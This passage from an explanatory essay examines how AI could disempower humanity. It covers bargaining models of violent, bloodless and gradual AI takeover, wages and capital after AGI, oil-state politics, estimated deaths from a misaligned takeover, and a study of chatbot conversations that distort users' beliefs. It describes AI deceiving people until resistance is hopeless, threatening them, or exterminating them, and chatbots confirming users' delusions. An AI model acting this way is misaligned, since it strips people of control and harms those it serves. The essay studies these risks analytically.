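Here $x_h$ is the share of resources that would make people as well off as before. The term $1-\theta$ is the part of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation, and $\gamma$ is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a share of what the AI could produce.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only 10 percent of them to live as they did before. If 3 percent of the AI's output depends on people and they could destroy another 3 percent, their leverage is 6 percent. That is less than the 10 percent they need, so any deal the AI would accept leaves them worse off. If resources became twenty times as productive, people would need only 5 percent, and a deal could leave them slightly richer than before. The AI would still hold about 95 percent of the resources, so this would be relative disempowerment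 at best.

Mohseni assumes, but doesn't claim to prove, that human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. If AIs kept needing something that only people could supply, the problem might never arise. That would also depend on who controlled the supply. If several groups could provide what the AIs needed, the AIs could play them off against each other. If one small group controlled it, that group might prosper while everyone else lost out.

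People may want to be able to correct the AI as well as to be well off. Mohseni finds that the AI will accept this control only if it cares about people to some degree, even if its own goal is limited and feeding and housing people takes few resources. The more likely people are to use their control to correct it, the more it has to care about them.

### Conflict on the four routes

The four routes to sidelining differ in how much conflict they need.

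| Route | Fighting between people and AI | Role of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Violent seizure | Required | May come first, but an attack could be a surprise |
| Bloodless seizure | None | Often decisive, unless the AI wins by deception |
| Gradual disempowerment | None required | May appear if people try to reverse the process |
| Handover | None required | None if people choose freely, but possible if they try to take control back |

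Of the ways humanity could lose its say over the future, only a violent seizure requires a fight. If both sides can bargain, a fight is most likely when they misjudge each other's strength or when power is about to shift. A very strong AI might also attack because it would lose almost nothing by fighting. But it might not need to, since people who knew they would be defeated could give in.

Czechoslovakia shows how a bloodless seizure can work. In March 1939, German leaders threatened to bomb Prague. The president, Emil Hácha, ordered his army not to resist, and German troops entered the city the same day. In the illustration, people are in Hácha's position once the AI's chance of winning reaches 0.8, because they can then expect to gain nothing by fighting. An AI could also deceive people until resistance was hopeless, and then it might not even need to threaten them.

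Gradual disempowerment can happen without a battle or an ultimatum, and the bargaining model suggests why people might never find a good time to fight. Suppose the AI's chance of winning starts at 0.5 and rises by one percentage point a year. Fighting is worth 0.30 to humans this year and 0.29 next year. If this year counts for 2 percent of everything still at stake, the AI can make waiting worthwhile by leaving humans about 79 percent of this year's resources. Smaller offers are enough in later years. After 30 years the AI's chance of winning is 0.8 and fighting is worth nothing to humans, so the AI no longer has to offer them anything.

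In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no AI needs to make such offers. Cheaper goods and rising investments could have the same effect by making each further step seem better than a costly attempt to stop. Slow change therefore makes war less likely but doesn't protect people's influence. Violence could still break out between governments and citizens who wanted their influence back.

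If people freely choose to hand control to an AI, the handover involves no conflict with it. If they agree only because refusing would be hopeless, the handover is much closer to a bloodless seizure of power.

A handover could also cause a war between countries. If one government were about to put a powerful AI in charge, its rivals might attack while they still could. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which the United States gains a decisive military advantage from AI and wants to convince its adversaries that it won't abuse that advantage. The paper finds that this would be hard if the adversaries were sure that the United States would gain the advantage and use it against them. But in the more likely case that they are unsure, it finds that even imperfect reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. A government planning a handover would have to reassure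 its rivals about the future behavior of an AI that it would no longer control.

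## Whether votes and property keep their force when human labour is not needed

If people and AI never fight, people could still shape the future through property and votes, since they own nearly everything of value and in many countries choose the government. Barnett thinks humanity could live on its investments, but Kulveit and colleagues think spending and votes give people influence partly because institutions need human workers.

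### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages as the economy approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. They treat work as a collection of very small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and this level rises each year. The tasks depend on one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so doing more of one achieves little without more of the others.

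Automation then has two opposite effects on wages. It makes the easy tasks cheap, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. But it also pushes workers into a shrinking set of tasks, where they compete with one another. Labour stays scarcer than machinery, and so better paid, only while the automated fraction of tasks $\Phi$ satisfies

$$\Phi<\frac{K}{K+L}$$

Here $K$ is the amount of machinery and $L$ the amount of labour, both measured by how much of an automated task they can do. In one example there is ten times as much machinery as labour, so the limit is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The wage is 1 when machines do nothing, climbs to nearly 7 when they do a little over 80 percent of tasks, and falls back to 1 by 91 percent. Judging automation by its first four-fifths would therefore give too favourable a view of its effect on workers.

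That example holds the amount of machinery fixed. In a growing economy, people keep building machines, which makes labour scarcer by comparison and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race between automation and this build-up of machines.

| Scenario | Wages |
|---|---|
| Each year machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
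| Full automation after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With full automation, the paper's formula and starting values imply that wages end about 64 percent below where they began. Output grows much faster than before, at 18 percent a year in the 20-year scenario.

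Some of the assumptions could be too pessimistic, since people might insist on human judges and priests even if machines could do the work, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. Others could be too optimistic. If a tenth of income goes to resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, labour stops being scarce after about 25 years even in the first scenario.

The model's most important assumption for human influence is that a single household, which stands for everyone, supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When its wages collapse, its investments more than make up for the loss. The model therefore can't show what would happen to someone who owns nothing.

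Restrepo seems more hopeful about pay. He shows that total wages would end up no lower than before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He concedes that this fails if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce resources, but he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy.

The two models disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages also end exactly where they would be if workers had no machines. The collapse in their model is a fall from today's wages, which are high partly because today's machines need workers. In both models, labour's share of income approaches zero after full automation, and nearly all income goes to the owners of machines.

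### What labour's share shows so far

In the United States, workers' share of business output outside farming had already fallen to 52.7 percent by the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On a different measure, Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that employees' share of gross domestic income fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent. Much of this decline happened before companies started using chatbots, so AI can't be the main cause.

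Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, rejects the forecast that labour's share will fall and advises governments not to redesign their taxes around it. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If workers get 60 percent of an income of 100 and later 50 percent of an income of 150, their pay rises from 60 to 75. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would currently raise average wages while reducing labour's share.

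Rising wages would be good news for most workers in the near term. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages also rise in the years before a collapse, so a rise is poor evidence about what would happen once AI could do everything.

### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to owners, it matters a lot how widely ownership is spread. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and cheap houses are of little use for robot factories.

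Trammell suggests that after full automation the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everybody then saved equally and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The coefficient could rise above 0.95 because rich people tend to save more and can invest in private companies closed to everyone else.

In the past, accumulating capital partly corrected this kind of inequality. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers became more plentiful, their owners earned lower returns and workers earned higher wages. Robots that could use the hammers without workers would end this correction. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machinery and put their workers to better use.

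So humanity as a whole may be able to live off capital while most people cannot. Trammell proposes a steep global tax on capital, with an extra tax on large inheritances. Governments could set the capital tax high without worrying about discouraging work, but they would have to stop capital from moving abroad. An investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home if the return is 5 percent, but a year at most if the return is 100 percent.

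In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider an AI that owns all the capital while people live on a tax on it. They compare the tax to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If the AI's capital would grow 20 percent a year untaxed, it would still grow about 15 percent a year with a 4 percent tax, and people's income from the tax would grow at the same rate.

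People in that economy own nothing and get richer every year. But Korinek and Lockwood assume that a government can keep collecting the tax from the owner of everything, and they don't model why the owner would pay. They also recommend buying into AI companies early, for example through public investment funds, so that people would own a share before they needed the tax revenue.

### Whether owners would keep their share

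If every investor can hire equally good AI advisers, everyone's capital grows at the same rate and everyone's share of the total stays the same. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* presents this argument, from the blog No Set Gauge, as a reason to expect permanent inequality. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes the result as a static society with a "locked-in ruling caste". If people own everything at the start and shares never change, people will still own everything at the end, so the ruling caste would at least be human.

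Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that humanity's share of capital would shrink. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to own the factories and railways too. Within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force at best.

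In his account, wealth took new forms that landowners didn't understand. Most of the growth came from new firms, and nobody could buy a share in all of them. Many industrialists started with a small loan, reinvested their profits and hardly needed outside money again. Landowners could charge them rent, but only the industrialists knew how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they kept much of the gain. AI agents might build up their own capital in the same way.

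If newcomers capture even 1 percent of the total in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls to $0.99^n$ after $n$ rounds, which is less than half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, which would make their share fall much faster.

This part of the argument requires AIs to own things, or at least to control money that nobody can take from them. They currently have no legal right to property, and an obedient AI would pass its profits to its owner. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would deliberately let AIs own property in order to keep the peace between them and humans. The aristocracy's decline is also an imperfect precedent, because it was partly political. In Britain, for example, elected governments taxed large estates and in 1911 took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws.

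His remaining reason applies even if AIs never own anything. Shareholders have limited control over managers, who know the business better and pay closer attention to it. AI managers would think faster than their shareholders and run companies that were much harder to understand. People could therefore lose practical control long before they lost legal title.

But AI could also make owners more powerful. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within a week, largely because most of the staff had threatened to leave. A board whose staff were obedient AIs would not have faced that threat. The claim that owners will lose control is convincing only if the AIs don't reliably obey, or if their work is too complicated for owners to know what to ask for.

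Beren Millidge doesn't expect this to make people poor. He thinks nearly everyone might live better than today's billionaires even as humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He also thinks human political power would outlast human economic power. To keep people in control as well as comfortable, he would prevent the creation of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently.

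### When AI directs most of the resources

A small difference in growth rates can move control quickly. Suppose AI directs 1 percent of the world's resources and these grow 25 percent a year, while people direct the other 99 percent, which grow 5 percent a year. The two amounts are equal when

$$1.25^t=99\times1.05^t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.25/1.05)}\approx 26\text{ years}$$

| Year | Directed by people | Directed by AI | AI's share |
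|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 161 | 9 | 5% |
| 20 | 263 | 87 | 25% |
| 30 | 428 | 808 | 65% |
| 40 | 697 | 7,523 | 92% |

People never get poorer in this example. After 30 years they direct more than four times as much as they did at the start, which is one reason they might not object. After ten years AI still directs only 5% of the total, so anyone who measured its share then would see little reason to worry.

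The growth rates matter much more than the starting share. If AI began with a 0.1 percent share, it would catch up about 13 years later. If AI's resources grew 10 percent a year, it would need about 99 years, and at 5 percent it would never catch up.

Most importantly, though, AI can "direct" resources that people own. Suppose people own everything in both columns. Some investors let AI make all the decisions and earn 25 percent a year. Others insist on approving each large decision, which slows everything down, and earn 5 percent. After 26 years, AI directs half of the world's wealth without human approval.

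If the first group can step in whenever they dislike the results, they have only delegated their decisions, like someone whose pension fund hires a good manager. But if stepping in cuts their return from 25 percent to 5 percent, few will do it for long, just as Harbour couldn't afford to keep its claims staff. If they can't understand the decisions well enough to object, their ownership gives them only an income. One test of their control is whether they could replace the AI with one that pursued different aims, and whether the new AI would then control the assets.

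So the illustration shows how soon human influence could come to depend on owners' ability to instruct the AI that works for them. It doesn't show that people lose control after 26 years. Owners could most easily keep this ability if all large owners had to accept the same limits, because none would then fall behind by exercising control. A government would have to impose those limits, and it would have to care what its citizens wanted.

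### Governments that don't need their citizens

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers gave their subjects rights largely because war was expensive. A king needed taxes and soldiers from people who could hide their grain or desert, so he had to bargain with them. Over centuries these bargains helped produce parliaments, courts and public services. In an earlier essay Tilly noted that many newer states got their weapons from abroad, sometimes in return for commodities, so their rulers had less need to bargain at home.

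Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a misaligned AI that nobody can punish should still take only part of human output if it expects to live off that output for a long time. People who lose everything produce less the next year, and they could even threaten to make no more than they need to survive. The argument is reasonable as long as people make something the AI wants. If machines make everything better and more cheaply, the AI has no such reason to leave people a share, and their threat would not deter it.

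States that depend on oil revenue come closest to a real test, because they can spend without taxing their citizens much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries and estimated that being as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Kevin Tsui (2011) used the timing and size of oil discoveries, which depend partly on luck. Finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades.

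Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) dispute the effect. They compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil made countries less democratic only after the 1970s, when governments took over the fields from foreign companies and could keep most of the profit. If they are right, the effect depends on who gets the money, as Tilly's theory would suggest.

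An experiment in the Congolese city of Kananga tested the link with taxes more directly. Jonathan Weigel (2020) compared randomly chosen neighbourhoods where officials collected property tax with neighbourhoods where they did not. Political participation, such as going to town hall meetings, was about 5 percentage points (31 percent) higher where collectors had come. People who pay for a government apparently demand more from it. The experiment can't show how a government treats people once it permanently stops needing their money.

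Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It saves the revenue in a public fund, worth about $2 trillion in 2025, which owns shares in thousands of companies and sells its shares in companies that break its ethical rules. Norway shows that citizens can own capital collectively and still have some say over how companies use it. But the fund pays for only about a quarter of government spending. Norwegians pay high taxes, most adults work, and both men and women can be called up for military service. Because the state still needs its citizens in these ways, Norway can't show what would happen if a state no longer needed them.

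Qatar is closer to one. Its citizens are about a tenth of the population, foreigners do most of the work, and gas revenue helps make Qataris some of the richest people in the world. The ruling family makes the major decisions. In 2024 Qataris voted in a referendum to end elections to the national legislature, three years after holding the first. As in Saudi Arabia, this resembles relative disempowerment, except that other humans have the power. The foreign workers have even less say than the citizens, so doing nearly all the work doesn't necessarily bring influence. Unlike those workers, though, an advanced AI might be able to outthink the people it works for.

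### How far the comparison with oil carries

The oil studies probably understate the danger in one respect, because every oil state has still needed people to guard its palaces and staff its ministries. An effect of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale may be a poor guide to what would happen if machines could do those jobs too.

In other respects the comparison is too gloomy. Many oil-rich autocracies had never been stable democracies, whereas AI would arrive in countries with experienced courts, parties and voters. Kevin Morrison (2009) found that non-tax revenue tends to stabilise democracies and dictatorships alike. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966 despite depending heavily on diamonds, and in 2024 its voters removed a party that had governed for 58 years. But Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for four decades before its elected leaders dismantled the system.

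AI profits also differ from oil revenue in that they go to companies first, so a government has to tax them, and the companies may be able to leave the country. This could give the companies' owners the bargaining power that Tilly's taxpayers once had, while ordinary citizens lose it.

Trammell thinks democracy could survive the loss of labour's economic importance, though not by default. In his view, power can come from being needed for production or from being able to destroy things, and the ability to destroy may remain widespread. He compares the problem to physical fitness, which used to come from work and now requires going to the gym, but he doesn't say what the political equivalent would be. Giving millions of people the means to cause a disaster would be too dangerous a way to protect their votes, so countries would need to give citizens some safer kind of leverage, such as widely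 held capital or human control over the security forces.

The evidence suggests governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes tend to answer to them somewhat less, but strong institutions can offset this if they are already in place when the other income arrives. Norway's parliament passed the law setting up its oil fund in 1990, six years before the government made the first deposit. A country that wants its citizens to own part of an automated economy would likewise do well to make the rules first.

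## What would happen to people who no longer decide

People who had lost both their votes and their wealth could not make anyone keep them alive. Their survival would depend on how much of a burden it was to the AIs in charge, and on whether those AIs had any reason to accept it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about 50 percent of people on average, across outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to everyone's. He guesses that such a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction.

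Both figures assume that a takeover has happened. Greenblatt defines death broadly enough to include rewiring someone's brain so that they approve of the AI, and copying their mind into a computer if they would object to that on reflection. He counts an extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

### How the estimate adds up

AIs might kill people to take or keep power. They might have a goal that involves killing or altering people. Or people might die as a side effect of industry, if factories and power stations boiled the oceans or AIs broke up the biosphere for materials.

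Greenblatt thinks AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably through industry. But he gives an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight reason, and about an 80 percent chance that a slight reason would be enough to keep people alive. Multiplying the two gives 68 percent, which he raises to about 75 percent after smaller adjustments, mainly for AIs that care a lot about people or don't want rapid growth. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity.

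| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | All deaths, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A motive to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

The last row assumes that industry hasn't already killed everyone. The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, or about 22 percent after allowing for overlap, and Greenblatt rounds the total to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects all three causes together to kill about 35 percent of people. The expected share of deaths is therefore

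$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51$$

In a 2026 critique, John Clark Levin argues that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or everyone. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose early or exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail all at once. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep deaths low until they run out of room, and then deaths jump. Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die if there is a takeover. His argument is persuasive if the AI is only somewhat stronger than humanity, but weaker if the AI is so strong that resistance would hardly inconvenience it, because it would then have little need to exterminate anyone.

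All these numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". In an earlier online discussion he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 percent. His result depends most on his estimate of an 85 percent chance that AIs would have some reason to spare people. One reader who liked much of his reasoning would put that chance at 10 to 15 percent at most. At 15 percent, the chance that AIs have a slight reason to spare people and that it is enough for them to do so falls from 68 percent to 12 percent.

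### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt's 85 percent is high because even an extremely weak reason to keep people alive would count. He estimates that sparing them would probably delay the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose some resources during a delay, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach for good. But he thinks the loss would probably be well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use.

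With about that share of their resources, AIs could probably preserve Earth's environment. Moving people into shelters and letting the oceans boil would take less. Keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains might take a trillionth of the AIs' resources. An AI that barely cared about people might choose one of the less demanding options, so "survival" could include some bleak outcomes.

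An AI that could easily spare humanity might not do so. As Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting all of it could leave a gap for Earth and lose very little. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky adds that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so an AI could keep everyone alive with a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but it would have to want to.

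*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs might keep humanity alive because they learn from human writing. Most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it was safe and took very few resources, and AIs might pick up a similar attitude. The essay expects people to live well but never regain control. It argues that farm animals suffer because they are useful, whereas a superintelligence would have no use for people and so would lack that reason to mistreat them. Duvenaud holds nearly the opposite view, that being needed keeps people safe. Both could be right, since being useful protects people from neglect but exposes them to exploitation.

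Greenblatt also thinks AIs might keep people alive to trade with distant civilisations. AIs spreading through space might meet aliens who cared what had happened to humanity and would offer something in return for its survival. Some people extend the idea to civilisations that the AIs could never contact. An AI might spare its makers because it expects others that reason as it does to be similarly generous, including towards things it cares about. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist, or whether they would care about humans in particular when the AI could offer them a trillion happy creatures of another kind.

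### Soares and Christiano on an indifferent AI

Nate Soares gives a bleaker answer in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which considers an AI that doesn't care about people at all. The Sun has far more energy than Earth's plants and animals, but the AI could take both. It would use the biosphere as fuel as long as it got more energy out than it put in. If it then enclosed the Sun, Earth would freeze. Killing people would also stop them from building a rival, and would probably be easier than watching them forever. Being useful wouldn't protect people once the AI could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

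Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had skipped the main question of whether an AI would be completely indifferent. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on minor goals, such as protecting the environment or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He could see many ways for an AI to end up caring that much about the civilisation that created it, and no good argument that it wouldn't.

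He still thought there was about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AIs in which each needed to grow fast or grab resources. Weak AIs might also kill people to win, and some AIs might have goals that conflicted with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He considered each of these more likely than an indifferent AI killing people incidentally.

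Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what indifference would cause. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expected it to replace them with a version it preferred. He suggested that people trying to preserve nature might likewise end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered. He didn't rule out a small human future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he thought this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

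The two agree that complete indifference would be deadly. They disagree about how AIs come to have preferences, and Christiano's examples of generosity that takes little sacrifice all come from humans. The examples are more relevant because AIs learn from human writing, though an AI can learn what people value without valuing it. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) called the dispute unresolved, and it still seems to be, given the gap between 85 percent and 15 percent.

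### When a slight preference is not enough

Even an AI that preferred people to live might let them die if it was impatient. Suppose it values everything 5 percent less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay would then reduce the total value by about 0.4 percent, roughly four million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt finds this somewhat less worrying than it looks, because impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.

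Competition can make an AI lose even more by pausing to protect people. If two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month and one stops for a month to move people to safety, its rival ends up twice as large, and its own share of the total falls from a half to a third. The delay hardly affects how much the two could eventually have in total, but it could decide which of them gets it. Christiano's fear of wars between AIs is based on the same reasoning.

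An AI with a slight preference for sparing people might also never act on it, just as a man may sincerely prefer not to step on ants but never look down as he walks. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on small priorities that have little to do with their main work. He thinks AIs running a vast industrial project might do better, but he doesn't count on it.

An AI that cares slightly about people also might not give them even a small share of its resources. Someone who likes opera a thousand times as much as football may never go to a football match, rather than going one evening in a thousand. Suppose an AI would give up at most one star to save a thousand people, and so 8 million stars to save all 8 billion. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion, so a billionth of them is four galaxies, or some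 400 billion stars. This AI would let everyone die rather than give up that many stars, which is 50,000 times its limit.

Greenblatt has replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a small fraction of its resources, however much that amounts to. People often care in this way. Few would kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy, even if they could do a lot of good with it. But an AI that judged only how the universe ended up, and gave no special weight to those already alive, would kill them for the galaxy.

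### Losing land and energy to machines

If AI replaces people gradually, there may be no single AI able to spare them. People's survival then depends more on what they can afford. The competition that Greenblatt treats as an exception is normal in this scenario.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this could kill almost everyone without anyone intending it. In its story, robots win legal rights, take over nearly all work and come to outnumber humans as both customers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. In some regions pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the rest starve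 within a few years. Critch and Tsimerman present this outcome as possible but still avoidable.

Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first. In his interview with Wiblin, he imagines people enjoying cheap goods and luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling in size. The danger comes when land, power or another basic resource runs short. As machines become able to produce more on an acre, leaving that acre to one household means giving up more output.

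Growing richer would not necessarily protect that household. Suppose it spends 10 percent of its income on rent for the land it needs. If its income grows 5 percent a year and the rent grows 15 percent, the rent will equal its entire income after about 25 years, even though that income will have more than tripled.

A household that owned its land would gain from the rising price instead. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), which models an economy where automated production is very cheap but land and energy connections stay scarce, finds that who benefits depends heavily on who owns the scarce things. But owners could be forced out too. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares people to monkeys that own index funds and live in a valuable forest next to a human city. Companies bid enormous sums for the forest and the government taxes it heavily, until even the monkeys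 with investments have to sell, and rent then ruins them. Exempting homes and farms from such taxes would help for as long as the government kept the exemption. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and set people's incomes at whatever level it chose, possibly zero.

Sparing people also seems to take a larger share of resources in this setting. Greenblatt's billionth is a share of everything AIs might eventually reach in space, but farming takes up more than a third of Earth's land today, so companies competing on Earth would give up a lot by leaving farmland alone. They would have less reason to take it if the machine economy moved into space, or if people could grow their food on much less land.

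Duvenaud admits that this is one of the fuzzier parts of his account. Keeping people alive might be very cheap, and he can't rule out that they could live on a small rent forever. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, by which he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which people could survive. Neither he nor Critch and Tsimerman estimate how likely people are to starve.

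### Surviving without a say

The chance that people survive can be very different from the chance that they keep their influence. If there is a 20 percent chance of a takeover, Greenblatt's figures imply a 5 percent chance of extinction from a takeover and a 10 percent chance that the average person dies in one. But the chance that humanity loses its say through a takeover is the full 20 percent, because even a takeover that kills nobody ends human control. Gradual replacement and handover would further raise the chance that humanity loses its say, but it is much less clear how many deaths they would add.

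One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objected that a comfortable life without power depends on a fragile balance, because people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less, and AIs would start to share power if they valued people slightly more. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that the balance is less fragile. An AI that devoted a thousandth of its resources to people would be giving them a million times what he thinks their survival requires, and it would still control the other 99.9 percent. Developers who made AIs care a little about people might therefore save billions of lives in a takeover without giving the survivors any influence.

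Participants in the discussion of Soares's post disagreed about whether survival or control over the future matters more. One argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls distant galaxies, so nobody should tell them they will almost certainly die unless it is true. Soares suspected that people would change their minds on reflection. Greenblatt thought that moderate disagreements about the death toll probably shouldn't change what anyone does, since people would lose their power in a takeover even if they all survived it.

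## How many decisions have already moved to AI

If people are gradually losing influence to AI, some of the loss should already be measurable. Nobody has an overall count of the decisions AI makes. The available figures cover conversations, code, prescriptions, songs and jobs, and most of them measure how much work AI does rather than how much it decides. A secretary, for example, can type every letter in an office without deciding anything. Delegation becomes a lasting loss of influence only when people can't take the work back.

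### Personal decisions

The most detailed evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), which used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors were Anthropic researchers, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study counts people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. For example, a woman might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could disempower her by wrongly telling her that the land is scrub, by pressuring her to put jobs ahead of wildlife when she would normally do the opposite, or by writing a public comment for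 her that misstates her view. Relying on AI doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, just as a sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants.

Chat transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so the study mostly measures *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could easily distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. A visit to the doctor has this potential too, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but whether the patient loses anything depends on how the doctor behaves.

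One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe, for example. The ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly easy test to pass on a four-level scale. Anthropic gives approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

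| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

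The study found signs of actual distortion less often. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had done something that seemed to go against their own values, such as sending an AI-written message to a former partner and immediately regretting it. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

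Users mostly asked for this kind of help. They wanted to know what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and they rarely argued with the answer. They also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than usual. Approval dropped below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but it stayed high among those who had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. This resembles Christiano's point about Bob, since a company can easily measure whether Bob likes an answer but not whether it helped him. The researchers also tested a *preference model*, a system that scores possible answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, it scored such answers neither much higher nor much lower than others.

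The problem may be growing. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why. Users might have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people might have started sending in ratings.

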